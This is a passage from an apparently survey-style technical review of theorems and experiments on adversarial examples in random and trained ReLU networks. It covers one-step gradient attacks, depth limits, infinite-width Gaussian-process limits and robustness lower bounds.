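This vector, u, does not depend on the input. It works because a ReLU is half a linear function plus half an absolute value, max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so the network's output is (u·x)/2 plus a sum of absolute values. Since u is a Gaussian vector of length about 1, the linear part is half of a random linear classifier. The gradient is u/2 plus a second vector of length about 1/2 that changes with the input and is nearly at right angles to u. The angle between u and the gradient is therefore about 45° at any input fixed in advance. A step along u changes the output 0.71 times as fast as an equal step along the gradient, and the median distance to the boundary is 0.95 along u, compared with 0.67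 along the gradient.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) that u has a positive inner product with the gradient at all n inputs of a data set at once. The probability of failure is at most n times a quantity that shrinks exponentially in both d and the width, so the data set can be very large. In a simplified model where each neuron is on or off by a coin flip, they found that the inner product has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of about 1/d + 5/(4k). At d = 784 and k = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 0.04.

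An attacker still has to subtract a multiple of u when the output is positive and add it when the output is negative, so one fixed vector flips only about half of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues collected the one-step perturbations that raise the training loss for many images. Each is a multiple of the gradient, with a sign that depends on the image's label, so the perturbations for the two labels lie on opposite sides of the plane perpendicular to u, and a linear classifier can separate them perfectly.

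In trained image classifiers, a single perturbation can change the network's labels for most images, with no need to choose its sign for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that finds such a perturbation by going through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does so, then shrinks the result to a fixed maximum length if necessary. Perturbations 4% as long as the average image changed the labels of 82% to 90% of 50,000 validation images on each of six networks. On one of the networks, random noise of the same length changed about 10%.

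The number of classes probably explains why one sign was enough. These networks choose among 1,000 labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal pattern makes a network assign most images to a few dominant labels. A pattern that pushes every image towards one label changes nearly all the answers when there are 1,000 classes, but only about half when there are two.

To explain the patterns, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbations for many images and found that most of them lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. Adding a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed the labels of 38% of new images. Random ReLU networks have an extreme form of this structure, since a single direction accounts for half of the gradient's squared length at every input.

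In trained networks the shared part seems much weaker. From the figures of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the shortest perturbation for one image is about 50 units long in their pixel scale, while their universal pattern is 2,000 units long. They did not look for the shortest universal pattern, but this factor of 40 is still far larger than the factor of 1.4 in a random network. The theorem also does not cover patterns that carry over from one network to another, because two independent random networks have unrelated vectors u. Yet a pattern computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes patterns that carry over between versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and between data sets and tasks. Such transfer must come from what the networks learn or from shared design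 features, and a random fully connected network has neither.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the common direction while training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a learning rate of 0.001, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout training and also did well on perturbations of new images. With a rate of 0.1, which moves the weights far from their random start, the fit got worse, though the perturbations were still easier to classify than the photographs themselves. Part of the decline occurs because the network's errors at the last layer carry less information about the label once it fits the training labels well. The fit recovered somewhat when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the loss to offset this.

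### Simulations

Bubeck and colleagues tested the theorems on ReLU networks with 1 to 6 hidden layers of equal width. The input dimension d ranged from 10 to 500, and the width ranged from 10 to a million for one hidden layer, but GPU memory limited the deeper networks to smaller widths. For each combination they drew 100 random networks and, for each network, 100 random inputs x of length √d. For each input they computed the gradient once and searched along it for the smallest |η| below 20 at which f(x + η∇f(x)) and f(x) have opposite signs.

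With one hidden layer, the output changed sign in every case once d and k were both larger than 50. The smallest |η| and the length of the gradient both stayed roughly constant as d and k grew. The input's length grows from 3.2 to 22.4 between d = 10 and d = 500, so the perturbation became a shrinking share of it, as the theorems predict. The results also held at widths below and around d, where the preprint's version of Theorem 2 does not apply. Networks with Gaussian output weights behaved similarly.

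The share of cases with a sign change means less than it seems to, because the search allowed long steps. With a gradient of length 0.71, an η of 20 gives a perturbation of length 14, twice the length of the input at d = 50. The average of the smallest |η| is better evidence. It includes only the cases in which the search succeeded, but the search always succeeded with one hidden layer and d and k above 50. For comparison, a linear prediction for a wide network with one hidden layer gives an average |η| of 1.13, which is a perturbation of length 0.8.

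Some failures at small widths are unavoidable. In a network with ten neurons, all ten output signs agree with probability 1/512, and the output then never changes sign.

In networks with two to six hidden layers, the average |η| also stayed roughly constant, and all the signs changed once d and k were large enough, but the d and k needed grew with the number of layers. Neither theorem covers these networks, and Daniely and Schacham's theorem doesn't either, because the networks' hidden layers do not shrink. Bubeck and colleagues presented the results as experimental support for the conjecture that random networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples.

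## Deep random ReLU networks and the limit on depth

Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result from one hidden layer to any fixed number of hidden layers. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network that is deep enough gives the same answer to every input. Their networks have ℓ hidden layers, Gaussian weights and no biases, and the widths may rise and fall from layer to layer.

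### One gradient step at any fixed depth

Let d_min be the smallest and d_max the largest of the input dimension d and the ℓ hidden widths. Theorem 1.1 assumes

d_min ≥ c₁ (ln d_max)^(c₂) · ln(1/γ),

where γ is the allowed probability of failure and c₁ and c₂ depend only on ℓ. For any non-zero input fixed before the draw of the weights, one gradient step then flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − γ. The new output is also at least as large in absolute value as the old one. For an input of length √d, the step has length at most c₃√ln(1/γ), where c₃ depends only on ℓ, so it is a fraction of order 1/√d of the input.

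Any positive power of d eventually exceeds any power of ln d, so the condition holds for large d whenever each width is at most a fixed power of every other, as with hidden layers of width d², √d and d³. Daniely and Schacham's theorem required every layer to be much narrower than the one before. With a single hidden layer, the new theorem also covers ReLU networks about as wide as the input, a case between those covered by Daniely and Schacham and by the April 2021 preprint of Bubeck and colleagues. The new theorem does not cover layers whose width stays constant as d grows or is exponential in d.

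### Activation patterns as coin flips

The weights of a random ReLU network also decide which neurons are on, and this dependence makes the gradient hard to analyse. Lemma 2.1 removes it for a fixed input. Write a neuron's weight vector as s·v, where the sign s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of v. Given v, the neuron is on for exactly one of the two signs, so its state is a fair coin flip. When the neuron is on, s still multiplies its contribution, but the next layer multiplies that contribution by weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, and the sign makes no difference to the distribution. The gradient at x therefore has exactly the same distribution as

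W_{ℓ+1} D_ℓ W_ℓ ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that keeps or deletes each neuron of its layer by an independent coin flip.

With high probability, at least a third of the neurons in every layer are active. Removing the inactive ones leaves a product of ordinary Gaussian matrices, each of which shortens a given vector by at most a factor of two. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the gradient has length at least 2^(−(ℓ+1)) and the output is at most a constant times 2^ℓ √ln(1/γ).

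The lemma also implies that, in a network without biases, the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ has the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, apart from the rare draws in which a whole layer is off and the gradient is zero. The rows of W₁ have no preferred direction, so the gradient at x points in a uniformly random direction at any depth, and the output is exactly ∇f(x)·x. The median ratio is 0.67 with one hidden layer or with a thousand. Depth can therefore change how accurate the linear approximation is, but not where it places the boundary. The proof doesn't use this sharper result. It bounds the output and the gradient separately, which is why the constant c₃ in the theorem grows exponentially with ℓ.

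### Changing one layer at a time

Let y be a point near x. To compare the gradients at x and y, Bartlett and colleagues start with the product of matrices at x and replace the activation patterns by those at y, beginning with the first layer. Each replacement changes the product by one term, and the ℓ terms add up to the whole difference. The term for layer j is a product of three factors:

- the gradient of the output with respect to layer j, with the patterns of x;
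- a diagonal matrix that is non-zero only for the neurons of layer j that switch between x and y;
- the map from the input to layer j before its ReLUs, with the patterns of y.

The first factor is a vector with a random direction and a length of at most about 2^ℓ. If few neurons switch, the second factor keeps only a few of the vector's entries, so the product is short.

As in the proofs for shallower networks, this has to hold for every y in a ball around x at once, so the proof uses a grid of points to approximate the ball. But in deep networks, a grid over the input can have too many points. Suppose the input has 784 numbers and a later layer has 100 neurons. The number of grid points is exponential in 784, while the chance of a failure in the later layer at any one point is exponentially small only in 100, so the sum of these chances can exceed 1 and give no useful bound.

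Bartlett and colleagues solve this by starting a new grid at every layer narrower than all the layers before it. After a layer of 100 neurons, the image of the ball lies in 100 dimensions, so the number of grid points there is exponential only in 100. For any later layer j, the size of the grid therefore depends on the width of the narrowest earlier layer, counting the input as a layer. They call this the bottleneck layer for layer j.

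The second factor needs one of two arguments, depending on how much wider layer j is than its bottleneck. If the ratio of their widths is at most (ℓ ln d_max)^(20ℓ), they count the neurons that can switch, as Daniely and Schacham did. If layer j is wider than that, they follow Bubeck and colleagues. The union bound over the bottleneck's grid controls the term at the grid points. Between a grid point and its neighbours, the number of neurons that switch is at most four times the bottleneck's width, which is a negligible share of such a wide layer.

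Within the ball, the gradient changes by an amount that tends to zero as the widths grow, while its length stays above 2^(−(ℓ+1)). The single-step inequality then implies that the output changes sign. The published proof takes a step longer than the theorem allows by a factor of ln d, but replacing ln d with a large enough constant also works because the output is already bounded.

Near-linearity makes a network fragile only if the output is also small compared with the length of the input times the length of the gradient, which random weights ensure. Bartlett and colleagues point to two defences that treat near-linearity differently. Madry and colleagues identified local near-linearity as a cause of adversarial examples and designed a training method that tries to remove it. Qin and colleagues instead keep the network nearly linear around each training input and train it so that a single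 step does not change the answer.

### The size of the constants

Daniely and Mehalel call the width condition in Theorem 1.1 "a very mild assumption". That is true of how fast the widths must grow, but the numbers are enormous. The proof asks for

d_min ≥ (Cℓ ln d_max)^(240ℓ) · ln(1/γ),

with an unspecified constant C. The exponent is so large because each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to about √(Cℓ ln d_max), and the bottleneck has to be wide enough to absorb the product of all these factors along with several similar losses.

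With C = 1, one hidden layer and d_max = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 10^200, even before multiplying by ln(1/γ), while d_min can't exceed 1,000. The right-hand side grows only slowly with d_max, so large enough dimensions can satisfy the condition. If the input and the single hidden layer have the same size, that size has to be about 10^781, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. With two hidden layers, the required size is about 10^1890.

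The proof shows that the network is nearly linear within a distance of √d_min/(ℓ ln d_max)^(80ℓ) of the input. With 784 inputs and 784 hidden neurons, this distance is about 10^(−64), whereas the decision boundary is typically about 0.67 away.

No network that anyone has built satisfies the assumption of Theorem 1.1, so the theorem does not apply to any of them. It describes the limit as the input dimension d grows. If the depth stays fixed and the widths stay polynomially related, the perturbation needed to flip the output, as a fraction of the input's length, shrinks like 1/√d for any choice of widths within that range. The theorem does not give an input dimension at which this behaviour begins to show.

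The proof's constants do not estimate the input dimension at which adversarial examples appear, because the proof allows for the worst case at every layer and grid point. In the simulations of Bubeck and colleagues, small perturbations already flipped the output of random networks with up to six hidden layers at input dimensions of 500 or less. Experiments like these provide the main evidence at realistic sizes, but the theorem is needed to show that the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

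### Networks so deep that the answer never changes

The second theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, Theorem 3.1, concerns networks whose hidden layers all have the same width k. It assumes that d is large enough, that the depth ℓ is at least d³, and that k lies between (ℓd)^20 and exp(√ℓ). With probability at least 0.9, all pairs of points x and y on the unit sphere then satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C√(ln d / d).

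When the right-hand side is below 1, the network's output has the same sign at every point on the sphere. Rescaling an input only rescales the output, so the same holds for all non-zero inputs. Such a network has no adversarial examples, because no perturbation flips the sign of its output, but it is useless as a classifier because it puts every input in one class.

For d = 784, the theorem again requires an impractically large network, with at least 482 million layers of more than 10^231 neurons each. But the mechanism behind the theorem is visible after only a few layers.

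Random ReLU layers make different inputs look alike. Weights with mean zero and no ReLU would roughly preserve the angle between two vectors. The ReLU then replaces all negative numbers with zero, so both results consist of non-negative numbers and have a positive inner product unless no neuron is on for both. For a very wide layer, two inputs at an angle θ come out with a correlation (the cosine of the new angle) of

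(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ,

with θ in radians. Start with two inputs at right angles, as two unrelated inputs in high dimension nearly are. Their cosine is 0 and the sine of the angle is 1, so after one layer the correlation is 1/π, or 0.318. This corresponds to an angle of 1.247 radians, with a sine of 0.948. The second layer gives 0.948/π + (1 − 1.247/π) × 0.318 = 0.302 + 0.192 = 0.494, and the third gives 0.605.

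The output is a random weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the probability that the network classifies two inputs differently is the angle between their activations in that layer divided by 180°.

| Hidden layers | Correlation of two inputs that start at right angles | Angle | Probability of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° | 40% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° | 34% |
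| 3 | 0.60 | 53° | 29% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° | 16% |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 2.7% |

For very deep networks, one minus the correlation approaches 9π²/(2ℓ²) (*Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, 2026), so the angle shrinks like 3π/ℓ. To prove Theorem 3.1, Bartlett and colleagues show that the correlations converge this way for all pairs of inputs at once and that the image of the sphere stays away from zero.

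These figures are for infinitely wide layers. In networks of ordinary width the inputs merge sooner, as Jakub and Nica (2023) calculated in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*. When the angle between the inputs is small, each layer of width n multiplies it by an additional factor of about e^(−1/n), so a hundred layers of 256 neurons shrink it by roughly another third. At a fixed width, the angle falls exponentially with depth, while the infinite-width formula predicts a decline like 1/ℓ. In simulations of 5,000 random networks with layers of 256 neurons and inputs about 6° apart, their formula closely matched the angles, and the infinite-width rule underestimated how fast they shrank.

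Jakub and Nica also studied how this affects training. They trained 45 architectures ten times on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Architectures for which they predicted a small angle at the start tended to reach lower test accuracy. Each run made only one pass through the training data, so the experiment cannot distinguish networks that learn slowly from networks that never learn well.

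### Steep everywhere and almost constant

It would be natural to expect that a nearly constant network has a tiny gradient. Relative to its output, it does not. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined how steep a random ReLU network can be anywhere. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in output to the length of the change in input, over all pairs of inputs. For networks without biases whose width is at least about dℓ⁶ ln(eℓ), they proved upper and lower bounds on it that differ only by a constant factor. In the scaling used here, both are of order

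2^(−ℓ/2) · √ln(eℓ).

The factor 2^(−ℓ/2) is also the typical size of the output, so the steepest slope relative to the output grows with depth, but very slowly. The square root is 1 for one hidden layer, 2.4 for 100 layers and 4.6 for 482 million.

The widths in Theorem 3.1 are large enough for this result, so the same network can be almost constant over the sphere and still have as large a gradient relative to its output as a shallow network. Its gradient changes direction so quickly that the rises and falls in the output cancel out. A single gradient step therefore hardly changes the output, even though the linear approximation predicts that its sign will flip.

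Dirksen and colleagues describe a large gradient as the key step in proofs that adversarial examples exist. In very deep networks the gradient is large enough but adversarial examples are still absent, so the proofs depend just as much on local linearity.

Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also limits how fragile wide random networks can be. On a typical input, the output is of order 2^(−ℓ/2), and it can't change faster than the Lipschitz constant allows, so flipping its sign takes a perturbation of length at least a constant divided by √ln(eℓ). At a fixed depth this length is a constant, so for typical inputs the rate of 1/√d in Theorem 1.1 cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

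### Between constant depth and d³

Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity to perturbations declines between the two regimes. For very wide networks, the angle formula allows a rough estimate. If the input moves a distance of 1 in a direction fixed in advance and at right angles to it, the angle between the old and new inputs is about 1/√d. At each layer, the share of neurons that switch is the current angle divided by π. The correlation between the two gradients is the product of the factors 1 − θᵢ/π, where θ₁, …, θ_ℓ are the angles at successive layers. This gives the following changes in the gradient, as a share of its length.

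| Hidden layers | d = 784 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 26% | 7% |
| 10 | 46% | 13% |
| 100 | 111% | 39% |

The single-step inequality needs a change below 50%. By this estimate, the change exceeds 50% at about 12 hidden layers for the handwritten digit and about 166 for the colour image, and this depth grows in proportion to √d. The real limits may be lower, because an attacker's step depends on the weights and can switch more neurons than a step in a direction fixed in advance.

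A second estimate gives the depth at which the answer becomes constant. The output of a deep, wide network is the sum of a part common to all inputs and a part that varies between them. The varying part is typically √(1 − c) times the size of the common part, where c is the correlation of two unrelated inputs, and at large depth ℓ this ratio is about 6.7/ℓ. The largest value of the varying part over the whole sphere is about √d times its typical size, up to a logarithmic factor. Once ℓ is well above 7√d (about 190 layers for the digit and 2,600 for the colour image), the varying part is too small to change the answer. Both estimates put the transition at a depth of order √d, far below the d³ in Theorem 3.1. They assume infinite width, and neither is a proof.

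At every depth, the isoperimetric inequality limits how far inputs with the network's more common answer can be from the boundary, based on the share of the sphere that the rarer answer covers. In a typical random network with ten very wide hidden layers, the rarer answer covers about 4% of the sphere, and at least half of the remaining inputs are within about 1.8 of an input with that answer. At a share of 0.1%, the distance is about 3.1. So short perturbations exist for most inputs until the network's answers become extremely one-sided. The inequality doesn't imply that a gradient step finds them, and at large depth that is doubtful because the gradient changes direction.

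### Other activation functions

The drift towards a constant function depends on the activation function and the variance of the weights. *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) describes two regimes for wide networks. In the ordered regime, all inputs end up with the same output as the depth grows. In the chaotic regime, the correlation of two different inputs settles below 1 however close together they start, so even a tiny perturbation leads to a different output. A random network with a clipped linear activation can be in either regime, depending on the variance of its weights. ReLU networks without biases lie exactly on the border, where the correlation still tends to 1 but much more slowly than in the ordered regime. More depth makes the output of a chaotic network more sensitive, and Theorem 3.1 has no counterpart for such networks.

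*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) showed that for activations such as ReLU and tanh, the expected size of the boundary between the two answers shrinks to zero, stays constant or grows exponentially with depth, depending on a single number. For a ReLU network without biases, that number is the slope of the correlation formula at θ = 0, which equals 1, so the expected size stays constant. This average is compatible with Theorem 3.1 because most very deep networks have no boundary at all, while the few whose common part happens to be close to zero have a very large and intricate one.

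## Random networks of any width, including infinite width

Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues had to assume that no layer is exponentially wide in the input dimension, because their union bounds fail at that width. This leaves open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones. Andrea Montanari and Yuchen Wu found that puzzling, because very wide networks of different widths generalise about equally well. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, their paper, removes the upper limit on width and also covers the infinitely wide network.

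### The Gaussian-process limit

Take the one-hidden-layer network of Bubeck and colleagues, with k neurons, weight vectors w_i and activation function ψ, but with Gaussian output weights a_i of variance 1/k in place of the random signs and the factor 1/√k. The outputs at two inputs x and y are sums of k independent terms. As k grows and d stays fixed, the central limit theorem makes the two outputs jointly Gaussian, and the same holds for any finite number of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its mean and covariance determine it completely. Here the mean is zero. For inputs of length √d at an angle θ, the covariance is

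K(x, y) = E[ψ(u)ψ(v)],

where u and v are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation cos θ. For the ReLU this works out to

K(x, y) = ½ · [(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ].

The bracket is the formula that gave the correlation of two inputs after one very wide ReLU layer.

The covariance between the network's outputs at x and −x is zero, so these outputs are independent, whereas a linear classifier always gives opposite outputs at opposite inputs. At d = 784, the outputs at two inputs a distance 1 apart typically differ by only 0.025, while each is about 0.71 in size. An attacker can change the output by more than this over the same distance by choosing a direction that depends on the network.

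Radford Neal proved the one-layer case in 1996, as *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts. That paper and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) cover networks with several hidden layers. Convergence at finitely many inputs is not quite enough for proofs about adversarial examples, because an attacker may search a whole ball around x. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) states the stronger result that the network converges as a whole random function.

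### One gradient step at any width

Theorem 2.1 of Montanari and Wu covers networks with one hidden layer. The activation ψ must be continuous, not constant, and differentiable almost everywhere, and its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than some power of its argument. The ReLU, tanh and t³ all qualify. An exponential grows too fast, and a threshold that jumps from 0 to 1 is not continuous. A network of such thresholds has zero gradient at almost every input, so a gradient step would not move the input.

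The input has length √d and does not depend on the weights. The theorem lets d and k go to infinity together, with no condition on how one relates to the other, so k may grow like ln d or like exp(exp(d)). The attacker moves the input by s∇f(x), against the sign of f(x), with a step size s chosen in advance. Given any sequence that tends to infinity, however slowly, some choice of s below that sequence makes the output change sign with high probability. With probability at least 1 − γ, the length of the step as a share of the input's length is at most

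(Cs/√d) · (1 + ln(1/γ)/√d) · (1 + 1/√(kγ)),

where C depends only on ψ. The step is therefore of length about s, and s can grow more slowly than the √(ln d) in Daniely and Schacham's theorem, though it cannot stay constant if the probability of success is to tend to 1.

The proof also gives the success rate of a fixed s. As d and k grow, the step lowers the absolute output by s·E[ψ′(X)²], where X is a standard Gaussian number, and the output itself becomes Gaussian with variance E[ψ(X)²]. For the ReLU, both averages are 1/2 and the gradient has length 0.71. A step of length L then flips the sign with probability P(|X| < L), which is 50% for L = 0.67 and 95% for L = 1.96, the same as for the random linear classifier. For tanh, the averages are about 0.46 and 0.39, and a step of length 0.62 flips half of the draws.

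Earlier theorems allowed steps many times longer than necessary, so this limit is a much better description of what an attacker needs. But Theorem 2.1 does not say how large d and k must be before the limit is accurate. Theorem 4.1 does, for activations whose slope is bounded by a constant L₀ ≥ 1. Its bound on the probability of failure includes the term

2C₀L₀ · (d^(−1/4) + k^(−1/4)),

with an unspecified constant C₀. Even if C₀ were 1 and the network infinitely wide, this term would be 38% for a ReLU network at d = 784 and 10% at d = 150,528. It falls below 5% only when d exceeds about 2.5 million. The theorem is still far more informative about large networks than Theorem 1.1 of Bartlett and colleagues, whose condition no real network meets.

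Theorem 5.1 extends the result to any fixed number of hidden layers. Every width must tend to infinity with d, which excludes layers of constant width, but the widths can grow at unrelated rates and the layers can have different activations. The constant in the bound on the step depends on the depth as well as on ψ, and the theorem gives no explicit success probability.

Montanari and Wu describe the nearly constant networks of Bartlett and colleagues as exponentially deep, although d³ layers are enough in that theorem. They leave open whether a single gradient step still finds adversarial examples in very deep networks that give each answer to a fair share of inputs, but they expect it to do so less easily.

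### Comparing two outputs

The earlier proofs showed that the gradient barely changes anywhere in a ball around x. Montanari and Wu consider only the outputs before and after the step, and work out their joint distribution.

Let g_i = w_i·x be the input to neuron i. The step changes it by s times w_i·∇f(x), with a sign that depends on f(x). The gradient ∇f(x) is the sum of a_jψ′(g_j)w_j over all neurons j. In w_i·∇f(x), the j = i term is about a_iψ′(g_i), which has size 1/√k, because w_i has length about 1. The other terms come from the overlaps of w_i with the other weight vectors. These overlaps have size about 1/√d and random signs, so together the terms behave like noise of size 1/√d.

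In a wide network, the noise shifts a typical active neuron's input much more than the first part does, but it changes the output much less. For a ReLU network with d = 784 and a million neurons, a step with s = 1 shifts that input by about 0.001 through the first part and by about 0.025 through the noise. The output adds up the neurons with weights a_i. The first part is proportional to a_i, so it makes every active neuron move the output in the same direction, and together they change it by 0.5. The noise is unrelated to a_i, so its effects mostly cancel and change the output by about 0.02.

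This calculation treats the noise as independent of everything else, which needs a proof, because the gradient and the neuron inputs come from the same weights. Montanari and Wu use a technique they call Gaussian conditioning. The activation pattern depends on the weight matrix W only through the vector Wx. As in Bubeck and colleagues' calculation of the gradient's length, the rest of W is independent of Wx, so one can replace it with a fresh copy. Montanari and Wu apply the same idea a second time to the matrix product WWᵀ that appears in the neuron inputs after the step. The new input to neuron i is then exactly

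(1 − μ)g_i − βb_iψ′(g_i) − νu_i,

where b_i = √k·a_i and u_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The coefficients μ, β and ν are the same for every neuron, and they are about 1/d, 1/√k and 1/√d in size.

If the three coefficients were fixed, the output after the step would be a sum of independent terms, and the ordinary central limit theorem would describe it. Because they depend on the weights, Montanari and Wu prove that the limit holds for all small values of the three at once. The width no longer matters because the proof only has to cover a small cube in three dimensions, whatever d and k are, whereas Bubeck and colleagues needed a grid in 2d dimensions.

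In deeper networks the proof goes through the layers in order. At each layer, the change again consists of a slight rescaling, a multiple of the output's gradient with respect to that layer, and fresh noise. Conditioning on what the earlier layers have used makes the noise independent at each layer. Montanari and Wu show that the multiple of the gradient is still present at the last layer and changes the output enough to flip its sign.

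Because of this shortcut, the theorem shows only that a network is close to linear along its gradient. It does not cover the rest of the ball, so it does not rule out a closer boundary in another direction, even for an infinitely wide network.

### How close the boundary can be

De Palma and colleagues rule that out, up to logarithmic factors. They work directly with the Gaussian process, so their ReLU networks have infinite width. The networks can include fully connected layers, convolutions (layers that apply the same weights at every image position), skip connections and pooling, with or without biases. For a fixed input, they bound the probability that the boundary lies within a given ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates.

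Given the output f(x₀), the function near x₀ is still Gaussian. It equals a mean close to f(x₀) plus a fluctuation that is zero at x₀ and grows with distance from it. The decision boundary enters the ball of radius r around x₀ only if the fluctuation is large enough to cancel the mean somewhere in the ball. A theorem of Dudley bounds the expected size of the largest fluctuation by counting how many small balls are needed to cover this ball, and the Borell–TIS inequality shows that the largest fluctuation rarely exceeds its expected size by much. So the boundary is unlikely to enter the ball unless |f(x₀)| is below a threshold proportional to r. Since f(x₀) is Gaussian, the probability that |f(x₀)| is that small is roughly proportional to r.

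For a fully connected network and an input of length √d, the result is that with probability at least 1 − γ there is no boundary point within ℓ1 distance

r = γ√(πd) / (12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d · √(ln 2d) + 2√π).

Neither the depth nor the variance of the weights appears in the bound. A change of ℓp length t has ℓ1 length at most d^(1−1/p)·t, so a bound for ℓ1 gives a bound for every other p. When the input's coordinates are about 1 in size, the distances grow as follows, ignoring logarithms.

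| Norm | Length of the input | Smallest possible order of the distance | Distance as a share of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | d | √d | 1/√d |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1 | 1/√d |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1/√d | 1/√d |

The constants are loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. At d = 784 and γ = 5%, the formula guarantees an ℓ1 distance of 0.014, which implies an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.0005. In 95% of draws, a random linear classifier has an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.063, about 130 times as large. Dirksen and colleagues' Lipschitz bound gives a lower bound without a logarithm in d for fully connected networks, but De Palma and colleagues' result covers more architectures.

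In a convolutional network, the guarantee also weakens as the network shrinks the image before the final layers. It weakens by the square root of the ratio between the number of input positions and the number left at the end. For example, if a network averages over all 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 image, the guarantee is 32 times weaker.

De Palma and colleagues also show that, with probability at least 95%, a fully connected network's answer stays the same when the input moves by up to 3% of its length in a direction chosen independently of the network. This percentage does not depend on d. For the colour image, a step six times shorter along the gradient changes the answer of a random linear classifier in 95% of draws.

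### The same scaling as a guarantee and as a weakness

De Palma and colleagues prove that the decision boundary is rarely much closer to an input x than ‖x‖/√d, and the gradient-step theorems imply that it is rarely much farther away. These lower and upper bounds are compatible, so De Palma and colleagues can put the word "guarantees" in their title while Bubeck and colleagues treat a perturbation of length ‖x‖/√d as an attack.

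De Palma and colleagues say in their abstract that the distance to the decision boundary scales like ‖x‖/√d, but they prove only the lower bound themselves. For the upper bound, they rely on concentration theorems by Shafahi and colleagues and others, which need spread-out data and a classifier that gives both answers reasonably often. Montanari and Wu prove an upper bound for fully connected networks of fixed depth, at any fixed input and without conditions on the data. There is no upper bound for very deep networks. When a network's answer never changes, the lower bound still holds, but the distance to the boundary is infinite, so the scaling is not quite as universal as De Palma and colleagues claim.

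The lower bound is a weak guarantee of robustness, because the perturbation size guaranteed to be safe shrinks relative to the input's norm as the dimension grows.

De Palma and colleagues extend the guarantee to one kind of trained network. Suppose that a random network labels the training data, and that a learner then performs Bayesian inference by drawing a classifier at random from all networks of the same kind that agree with those labels. Averaged over the possible labels, this classifier has the same distribution as an untrained network, so the same bound applies to it. But real labels do not come from a random network, and a guarantee that holds on average over label sets implies little about any particular set.

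### Attacks on random and trained networks

To test the scaling, De Palma and colleagues attacked untrained networks on images with three colour channels and pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The main network had three residual blocks (pairs of convolutional layers with a connection that skips them). At each input dimension they drew 200 networks and attacked each one on 10 random images. They ran four standard attacks for ℓ1 and three each for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each norm.

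For inputs of about 100 numbers or more, the median distance grew like √d in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank like 1/√d in ℓ∞, as predicted. Results for a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network and one with pooling were all consistent with this scaling. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, so the experiment directly supports the upper half of the scaling, which the theorem does not prove. The experiment also suggests that networks of ordinary width follow the infinite-width prediction, since the fully connected network had only 100 neurons in each of its two hidden layers.

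They then trained the residual network on two binary classification tasks. On MNIST it had to separate odd digits from even ones, and on CIFAR-10 it had to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. They trained for 15 passes through the data on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation or dropout. The attacks tried to change the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

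| Data set | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Effect of training on the ℓ1 distance, data-set images | Effect on random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.4% | little change | shorter |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 82.5% | about three times shorter | shorter |

The distances on MNIST therefore stayed nearly unchanged only for digits. For images of random pixels, which were not in the training data, the boundary moved closer on both data sets.

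De Palma and colleagues suggest that MNIST digits are easier to keep away from the boundary because they have the same plain background and fill most of the frame, while the objects in CIFAR-10 vary in size, angle and surroundings. They also point to the gap of 16.3 percentage points between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which may mean the network relied on noise-like patterns. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the two data sets differ in both respects. Each group in the CIFAR-10 task also mixes animals and vehicles, which may have forced the network to draw a more complicated boundary than a more natural grouping would.

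The theory also predicts that if the probability of a boundary within distance r is proportional to r, then the share of images with an adversarial example within r rises linearly with r. In the trained networks, this held for random images except at the largest distances. For training and test images, it also failed at the smallest distances, because the networks were confident about most of these images and few of them lay very close to the boundary.

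## Random convolutional networks

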